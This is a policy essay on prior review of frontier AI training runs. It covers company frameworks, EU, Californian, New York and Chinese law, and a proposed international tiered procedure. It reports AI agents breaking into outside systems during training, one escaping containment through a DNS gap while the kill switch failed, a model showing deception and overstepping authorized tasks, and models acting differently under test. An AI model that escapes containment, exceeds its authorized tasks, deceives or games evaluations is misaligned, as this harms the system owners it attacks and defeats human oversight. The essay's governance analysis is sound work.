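Much of the harm from AI also depends on users. A bomb of a given size at a given height produces roughly the same radiation belt whoever fires it, so one decision before the launch can cover nearly everything that matters. But the same AI model can help a programmer repair a flaw or help a criminal exploit it. A single authorization before training cannot settle how millions of people will use the model, so some supervision has to continue afterward. Users are not always to blame, however. The agent that attacked the Medicare portal, for example, was only supposed to be studying health spending.

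AI capability spreads by copying, and each copy works as well as the original. The electrons from Starfish Prime, by contrast, thinned out as they spread, and another country would have needed its own bomb and rocket to create a similar radiation belt. Anyone who obtains a published or stolen model avoids the whole cost of training it, and stolen methods make the next model cheaper to build. A single leak elsewhere can therefore make one government's refusal or one company's caution ineffective.

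Nuclear regulators also have physical units, such as kilotons for explosions and rem for radiation doses. AI has no agreed equivalent. Belfield would prefer to base rules directly on what a model can do, but he accepts training computation as a substitute because developers often discover a model's capabilities too late. A FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model, but it does not show whether the model can break into a hospital's computers or will keep trying after it meets an obstacle. OpenAI itself called the main model in the Hugging Face attack "highly persistent", a trait that a FLOP count would not have revealed.

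The substitute also weakens as methods improve. Belfield warned that algorithmic advances, or training spread across many sites, would undermine his proposals. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would then no longer cover the model, even though it would be no less dangerous.

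## Who authorizes frontier AI today

A company that wants to train a frontier model authorizes its own training run. US federal, EU and California officials have no general power to refuse a run in advance. China requires something close to permission, but only before developers offer a model to the public. Elsewhere, the law mostly requires developers to publish their own safety rules and report certain risks.

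### Starting and stopping a training run

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions to advance a model, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

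Much of the recent trouble arose in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, called for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, whereas a nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator.

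OpenAI has stopped training when it found its own evidence too weak. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August 2026 that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The reasons included the July attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Of the new precautions, monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

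OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as at release. The company wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was still planning the update in August 2026, when Astra appeared to have reached it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September. No law required anyone outside the company to agree with the rating, the safeguards or the launch.

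A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

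OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company has also built, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the system itself breaks down. Reaching that decision can take much longer. In August the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying, then gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, the agents would have an hour, and the 35 seconds would add little to the delay. For the clearest case, a model that reaches the internet during training, the company now stops the work automatically.

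### From staff use to release

Before OpenAI's employees can use a model for real work, it must pass tests of its behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it. It then leaves the sealed-off research computers and may reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. An outside reviewer relying on the old tests would probably have approved the model too.

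The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, and OpenAI's leadership decides. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which OpenAI sets. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

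The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation may be the strongest check inside the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. It is less clear whether the committee could stop a training run. The committee is not publicly known to have overruled the company's leadership.

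OpenAI's management has itself refused a release. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks. This is good evidence that an internal review can stop a valuable product, but weaker evidence that it would do so if a rival were about to overtake the company or if the faults were harder to see.

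Outside testers have a smaller role. 日本時事新聞 reports that third parties test OpenAI's most capable models before public release. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company decides whether a deployment "warrants" such testing, and promises it only when it is available and feasible. OpenAI may also shorten or redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or safety. The testers can advise against a release but cannot forbid it, and the framework does not provide for them to review a training run before it starts. Astronomers reviewing West Ford had a similar problem when the details of the needle dispenser stayed secret.

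### Promises a company can withdraw

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Anthropic had argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

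The unilateralist's curse partly supports Anthropic. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, one developer's promise never to do so reduces the chance that anyone does only from 65% to 61%. But this assumes that the other nine ignore the promise. A leading company that stops may persuade others that the danger is real, and it also reduces the competitive pressure on them to continue. Unlike a promise to use good judgment, a promise to pause gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

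Anthropic replied that its commitment to safety has not changed and that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim about safeguards is hard to accept in full, because Anthropic has disclosed incidents of its own.

The *Preparedness Framework* also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep stronger protections than the rival. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but not prevent one, since each company could lower its standards as a competitor's fell and still stay slightly ahead.

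A joint pause would avoid the problem of stopping alone. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of coordinating one with rival developers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The main companies had already signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

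### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will.

The second alternative can move the notice to before training starts. A developer planning a two-month run the size of Grok 4's has to reserve 100,000 chips well in advance, so it knows before the first day that the run will cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the two weeks start when it knows. If they started only when the run crossed the threshold, after about 28 hours, the Commission might not hear until day 15.

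The Commission receives the notice but cannot refuse the run. Before offering the model in Europe, the developer must assess and reduce its risks. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI follows, also requires a detailed report to the Commission and, with some exceptions, testing by independent evaluators. After release, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

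The act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer that uses a model only internally or keeps it out of Europe probably has no obligations to the Commission. The act would then not cover research models like the main one in the July attack.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these duties involves getting the state's approval or notifying it of a particular training run.

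SB 53 turns a company's published promises into legal duties, but the company writes the promises and can weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Voluntary commitments matter more than they used to because California can now enforce them. If a developer removes a promise to pause from its framework, California cannot enforce that promise. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million.

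Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal may not qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to the Australian agency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it also relies on published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a written safety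 plan and the ability to shut the model down.

#### The federal government

Between 2023 and January 2025, the United States required developers to report planned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the results of their safety tests, under President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and no known federal rule has replaced it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. A developer that declines the test, or dislikes the result, can still release the model. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. It is not known to have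 passed.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the July attack, OpenAI urges governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before deployment. Under a common rule, a cautious company would not have to fear that its rivals will gain by skipping the same tests. The rule could also favor large companies, which can more easily afford to comply than small ones.

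#### China

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators test the model, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before launch. The national standard that guides the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers to be acceptable.

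The review covers discrimination and privacy as well as political content, but it was not designed to test whether a model might escape from a research computer. The measures also exempt research and services that the Chinese public cannot use, so a Chinese developer can train a model and use it internally without this approval. If a service offered to the public breaks the rules, regulators can suspend it and impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

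| Rule | Before training | Before release | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice, if the model is meant for the European market | Risk assessment by the developer; no approval | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, above 10²⁶ FLOP | A published framework, but no notice of the run | Published report; no approval | Up to $1 million per violation |
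| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal testing | Nothing | Review, if the developer agrees | None |
| China's interim measures | Nothing | Approval in practice, for public services | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

A company with $20 billion in revenue would face a maximum European fine of $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Even the European fine could look affordable to a developer that expected to gain $10 billion from a model.

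#### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits over harm could cost a developer more than these fines. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protection (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A successful suit would increase *s*, the sponsor's share of the harm. Other developers would then have a financial reason to contain their agents better, even without a new law.

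A suit of this kind works best for moderate harm with an identifiable cause. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so companies can mostly leave the largest risks out of their calculations. The state also could not sue until the attack had happened. Foreseeability may be the hardest point to argue, because a court would have to decide what OpenAI should have expected from agents whose behaviour surprised their developers.

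### Who heard about the cryptographic weaknesses

In late 2026 two companies made discoveries that affected almost every internet user, and the order in which others found out depended on choices by the companies and the American government. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages secret and proves who sent them (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single software company could repair them for everyone.

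The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use. The three bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say these methods don't share the weaknesses.

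Britain had heard about the discovery by then, though not necessarily from the companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of its National Cyber Security Centre, said on 3 December that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed the discovery was new and valid, but said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His position resembled that of the British scientists whom the Americans kept informed "as a matter of courtesy" about the tests at Johnston Island.

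Some companies also knew before most governments are known to have. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his firm had been "briefed on something" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). That day, Cloudflare and seven other technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, urged organizations to change their encryption as soon as possible. Other allies may have received private warnings, but the companies' statement names only the American government.

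There is a good reason for this secrecy. A full description sent to every government would reach many that might use it to attack others, long before hospitals and banks could replace their systems. But a short warning to replace those systems would not reveal the method, and governments could have received one earlier. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much earlier, because they are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries.

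The choice to tell the American government first also matters. The NSA protects American networks, but it also intercepts foreign communications, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries have not yet fixed. Nothing public suggests that it used these weaknesses, but a foreign government would still have reason to prefer a warning from someone without that conflict of interest.

The companies justify the testing as a way to give defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. The American government may have been less sure. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) relays a report that the agency asked both companies to pause this work and limit anything further to a small team. The companies' statement mentions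 restricted access and new safeguards but no pause. If the report is right, the NSA asked for restraint rather than refusing permission.

### Consulting other countries

No known rule requires a developer or its government to consult other countries before a training run or a release. The European notice comes closest, because the Commission acts for 27 countries, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. Reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act go to US state offices, and China's filing goes to Chinese regulators. In space, Article IX gives other governments a right to request talks about a planned experiment. Even if Australia had known about the training run that reached its Medicare portal, it would have had no equivalent right.

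Under general international law, a government could argue that the duty to assess industrial projects and consult the states at risk also covers a training run whose agents might break into foreign computers. No court has decided the question. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would give that argument little support, since they cover only harm caused through an activity's physical consequences.

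Government experts at the United Nations agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out through computers. This norm is voluntary, and the word "knowingly" weakens it further for AI. The US government does not require developers to notify it of frontier training runs, so it may not know that a risky one is under way, in which case it cannot consult other countries about it.

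## How prior review of frontier AI could work between states

Plans for international review usually begin by requiring developers to report large training runs. Beyond that, some call only for tests before release, others would require permission before training, and one would ban frontier training altogether.

### What each proposal would control

The ban comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval. Smaller runs would not, and people could keep using existing models.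 The coalition would also forbid research into better ways of training general AI, because such research lets developers achieve more with less computation. The halt might last decades.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, prefer a treaty that allows frontier training under certain conditions. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models too.

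Belfield proposes introducing prior review in stages. Developers would first notify their government of a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need a regulator's approval before starting. At a separate "release gate", the regulator could refuse deployment after independent tests. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would align national rules and check compliance. Countries that did not comply could not import the most advanced chips.

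*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country might have to license frontier developers, models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using uncertified countries' AI.

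The least demanding plan is *The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the group thinks governments could agree on a reference band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond those of earlier models. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese technical framework already use reference points near 10²⁶ FLOP. The scheme would cover only cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Developers would test for these dangers before release but would not need permission to train.

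| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Chip rental for a run that size | What happens above it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²², then 10²⁴ | $5,600, then $560,000 | Approval, then a ban | Coalition led by the US and China |
| Trager and colleagues | About 10²⁴ | $560,000 | Licence | National regulators in certified countries |
| Scholefield and colleagues | For the institutes to set | – | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
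| Belfield | About 10²⁶, rising | $56 million | Approval before training and before release | National regulators, with an agency checking them |
| Strategic Foresight Group | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | $56–560 million | Tests before release | National governments |

The rental figures assume chips that each do a million billion operations a second and cost a hypothetical $2 an hour. They leave out staff, data and failed attempts. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues review sets a threshold of only 10²¹ FLOP, which a single such chip would reach in under twelve days. The highest proposed threshold is a million times the lowest. Moving from the top of that range to the bottom would extend the threshold's reach from a handful of companies to university laboratories.

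### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to review each other's training runs. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

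A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No results from the dialogue's planned November session appear to be public.

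The channel provides only notification, and only after something has gone wrong. It also connects just two governments, so Australia would not have learned through it about the break-in at its Medicare portal. US domestic policy also leans against compulsory review. GCSP reports that an order Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, but keeps this voluntary and rejects licensing.

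Supporters of stronger rules can still see the channel as a first step. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. A government that has to report incidents to other states has a reason to make its own developers report them to it first.

### A procedure built from the precedents

The proposals don't specify many of the steps an individual run would go through. Earlier controls on nuclear launches, ocean experiments and cross-border hazards suggest what those steps could be. The numbers in this version are illustrative.

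1. A developer that plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP tells its own government at least 90 days before the start. The government sends a summary to every member state. Smaller runs also need notice if they will let AI agents reach outside computers.
2. The developer submits a forecast with the notice, like the "impact hypothesis" in an ocean permit. It predicts what the model will be able to do at set points during training, and explains what its agents could reach and how staff would stop them.
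3. The national regulator places the run in a tier according to the worst plausible harm if the safeguards failed. Tier I means limited, repairable harm. Tier II means serious harm in several countries. Tier III means mass deaths or a model that governments might be unable to stop.
4. An independent panel sees every forecast and can move a run to a higher tier. It has 30 days to review runs in Tiers II and III. The member states choose and pay the panel jointly, so that neither the developer nor its government controls it.
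5. Other states then have 30 days to ask questions and object. The national regulator decides on Tier I and II runs and answers the objections in writing. A Tier III run needs approval from the country's head of government and from ten members of a council of fifteen states.
6. The authorization lapses if the model's abilities go beyond the forecast. The developer must stop until the panel has reviewed the run again. Internal use and release each need a new decision.

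The tiers resemble those in NSPM-20, the US presidential memorandum on launching spacecraft that carry nuclear systems, but NSPM-20 relies on estimated probabilities as small as one in a million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster that precisely. Assessing what a model could do if its safeguards failed is easier, although it still takes judgment.

The time limits are much shorter than the six months that the International Law Commission allows for replies about a hazardous project, which is several times as long as many training runs. If the panel or the other states miss their deadline, the procedure continues without them, so nobody can block a run by delaying.

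A vote avoids giving every state a veto. If each of the fifteen council members independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good run, at least one would do so 79% of the time, but six or more, enough to block the run, would do so only about 0.2% of the time. In practice, some governments would also vote for reasons other than safety.

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice suggested that states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case before the developer trains an especially capable model further. Gardels reproduces their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Experts would probably judge the evidence better than diplomats, but they would have less authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

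### An invented run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The company, the countries and the test results in this example are invented. A company in country A wants to train a general-purpose model on 100,000 chips. Training would take about 35 days, with each chip performing a million billion operations a second. The run would be 30 times the size that requires notice.

| Day | What happens | Who receives what | Who decides |
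|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files its notice and forecast | A's regulator gets the full file; every member state gets a summary | Nobody yet |
| 10 | The regulator chooses Tier II, because the company's last model could break into poorly protected hospitals | The panel gets access to the full file | The regulator, unless the panel raises the tier |
| 40 | The panel finds a software server through which agents might reach the internet | The regulator and company get the full report; other states get a version without trade secrets | The panel makes findings, not a decision |
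| 40–70 | Country B asks how soon it would hear of a break-in; country C asks how the training method works | B gets a promise of notice within 72 hours; C gets a refusal with reasons | The regulator |
| 80 | The regulator authorizes the run if the company removes the server | The company gets a permit; the public gets the written reasons | The regulator |
| 90 | Training starts | The panel gets test results after each 10²⁶ FLOP | The company, within the permit |
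| 113 | The second set of results goes beyond the forecast | The regulator, panel and council get an alert | The permit lapses automatically |

The company had predicted that after 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP the model would complete 10–20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, but it completes 45%. Training stops and the panel moves the run to Tier III. The panel spends 14 days testing the model, and other states have seven more days to respond. On day 134, eleven council members vote to let the run continue on computers with no outside connection, and A's head of government agrees. The remaining training takes about 12 days. The company must then apply again before its staff can use the model.

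If the chips stood idle during the 21-day stop, the rental would cost about $100 million, compared with $167 million for the whole run. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. It could also have lowered the risk of a stop by forecasting greater abilities, but that might have put the run in Tier III from the start. The company therefore has a reason to forecast honestly, provided the panel rejects forecasts as vague as "10–90%".

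The panel's tests are the weakest part of this procedure. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite an argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test. The panel could therefore find good reasons to stop a run, but finding none would be much weaker evidence of safety.

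Some researchers propose that developers should instead have to prove their models safe. That would shift the burden to the people who know most about the model. But it might amount to a ban if the standard were as strict as the proof "beyond doubt" that astronomers demanded before West Ford.

### Whether compute tracks danger

A fixed threshold covers less as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly saving that Scher and colleagues cite, it would take a little over three years before a developer could match the invented model without giving notice. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own, according to the same research.

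If governments cut the threshold to a third of its level each year to keep up, it would stand at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years. Renting chips for a run of that size would cost about $200,000 at the price assumed for today, so a rule that once covered a few giant companies would cover many universities. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead, so that it continues to cover only the frontier.

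A single FLOP count cannot account for how different dangers change over time. The threat from a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw may fade as defenders use similar models to repair their systems, but a model that can help someone design a pathogen may remain just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to train. A FLOP count works best for deciding which training runs to review, with the tier of review depending on what the model can do.

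Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether to count post-training and the computation a model uses after deployment. Leaving out post-training would have been a serious mistake in 2026, when agents broke into outside computers during that stage. The procedure should also add up all the runs that contribute to a model, or a company could avoid review by dividing one large run into several small ones. Even then, it could miss a kind of AI that needs little computation and hasn't been invented yet.

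### Whether anyone can find the chips

The equipment that trains a frontier model is hard to hide, unlike AI software. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes. Governments can therefore track new chips from the factory more easily than some nuclear equipment.

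Scholefield and colleagues rank the ways of checking by practicality. Customs and financial records come first, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite images and measurements of heat or electricity use. Inspections are harder to arrange, and devices built into the chips need more research. With one such device, an auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported run would answer too late, and the auditor would learn nothing else about its work.

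A data centre with just under 1,000 chips could avoid control under Trager and colleagues' licensing rule. One such centre would need more than nine years to complete the hypothetical training run, but a hundred working together could finish it in about five weeks. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest considering how close together chips are and how fast their connections are, and requiring data centres to report customers who train frontier models.

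Scher and colleagues want a much lower limit. They would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did a million billion operations a second, together they would reach the paper's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Enforcing the rule would mean finding chips that companies have already bought, some of which could be in small offices or secret government sites.

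The procedure above needs less than that, because it only has to find runs at least a thousand times larger than the smallest ones MIRI's researchers want to monitor. Customs records, electricity data and some inspections could probably reveal most attempts to run 100,000 chips in secret for a month. They would be much less useful for telling training from ordinary use at a known data centre, and would not show whether a declared run had a flaw in its containment, which mattered most in the break-ins of 2026.

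### How to protect secrets

A panel that examines the leading developers will learn things their competitors want to know. Governments with less advanced AI industries might join partly to get that information, and Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. They propose that national regulators deal with companies directly, while the international body checks only the regulators. That protects secrets well, but it relies on a government to report faithfully on companies it may want to succeed.

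The procedure could protect information without relying so heavily on the sponsor's government. Panel members could read the technical file in a secure room in country A and take only approved notes away. The IAEA took similar precautions when it began using national intelligence. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. In the most delicate cases, governments could brief its director general privately.

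Reviewers also don't need to know all of a company's secrets. If they know how much computation the company used and how well the model did on tests, they can estimate how efficient its methods are without learning the methods. They do need to examine in detail how the company keeps agents off the internet, so those details should not be kept secret from them the way the design of the West Ford needle dispenser was kept secret from astronomers.

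States outside the panel would receive only summaries and, if a model discovered a serious software flaw, a prompt warning that did not explain how to exploit it.

### If a government sees no "reason to believe"

Article IX lets a government avoid consultation by deciding that it has no reason to expect harmful interference. The FLOP threshold removes that choice for large runs, because the developer must give notice even if everyone expects the model to be harmless. A government could still place a dangerous run in Tier I, but the panel would see the forecast and could overrule the government.

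The harder case is a government that refuses to notify anyone. Other states could send fact-finders, as the International Law Commission's articles allow, and then restrict trade. Trager and colleagues suggest that each member write these restrictions into its own law in advance. Trade with an uncertified country would then stop unless governments agreed to continue it, whereas under most treaties governments must agree before they can punish anyone.

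This would put great pressure on a small country that depends on imported chips, but much less on the United States or China, because other countries rely on their technology. Trager and colleagues concede that if a key market left, others might follow and the system could collapse. The example of the IAEA is not very reassuring, because under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty it inspects the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while an AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers.

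Scher and colleagues would begin with sanctions against a country building superintelligence and would let coalition members escalate to "other means". A threat of force might deter a weak state, but against a nuclear power it could be more dangerous than the training run. The two leading powers would follow the procedure only if each thought the other's unreviewed runs were more dangerous than having its own runs reviewed.

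### Who speaks for states without frontier laboratories

MIRI's researchers would start with an executive council of just the United States and China, and add others as needed. Two members can decide faster than fifteen, and no arrangement would work without these two. But countries such as Australia would have no vote on runs that might reach their computers, and the two powers might agree to accept risks that fall mainly on everyone else.

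Trager and colleagues suggest a board with seats for both frontier and non-frontier states. The IAEA reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the list can change. On the invented council of fifteen, the five states with the most advanced AI industries could have reserved seats, and other states could elect the remaining ten members by region. The five could not then approve or block a Tier III run by themselves.

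A government that cannot understand the file gains little from having a vote. The panel could therefore employ staff to ask questions on behalf of countries that have few AI specialists. Trager and colleagues similarly propose that the international organization monitor companies for any government that lacks the staff to do so.

Countries without frontier laboratories also have some power. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes the Strategic Foresight Group's idea of "demand-side governance", in which these countries use their markets, public purchasing, investment and energy supplies to influence how companies deploy AI. Brazil or India could, for instance, refuse to buy a model whose developer had skipped review. This would affect a company that wanted to sell in those countries, but not one that trained a model only for internal use or for its own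 government.

### Incumbents, concentrated power and rivals

Any licensing requirement may protect large companies from smaller competitors. Belfield replies that each frontier developer does only one or two large training runs a year, and that compliance would cost little compared with training. This is convincing at 10²⁶ FLOP, because a company that can pay for the chips can pay for a review, but not at 10²² FLOP, where the review could easily cost more than the run. Under the procedure above, most developers just over the threshold would only have to give notice and submit a forecast, though even these requirements could become a burden if governments kept lowering the threshold.

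The worry about concentrated power is strongest for proposals that do more than review. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) would allow very risky models only inside a joint international laboratory, and would prohibit the most dangerous until adequate safety measures exist. A single laboratory would end the race between companies, but whoever controlled it would have the most powerful AI in the world. Scholefield and colleagues would subject such a laboratory to the same audits as everyone else, with no exemptions.

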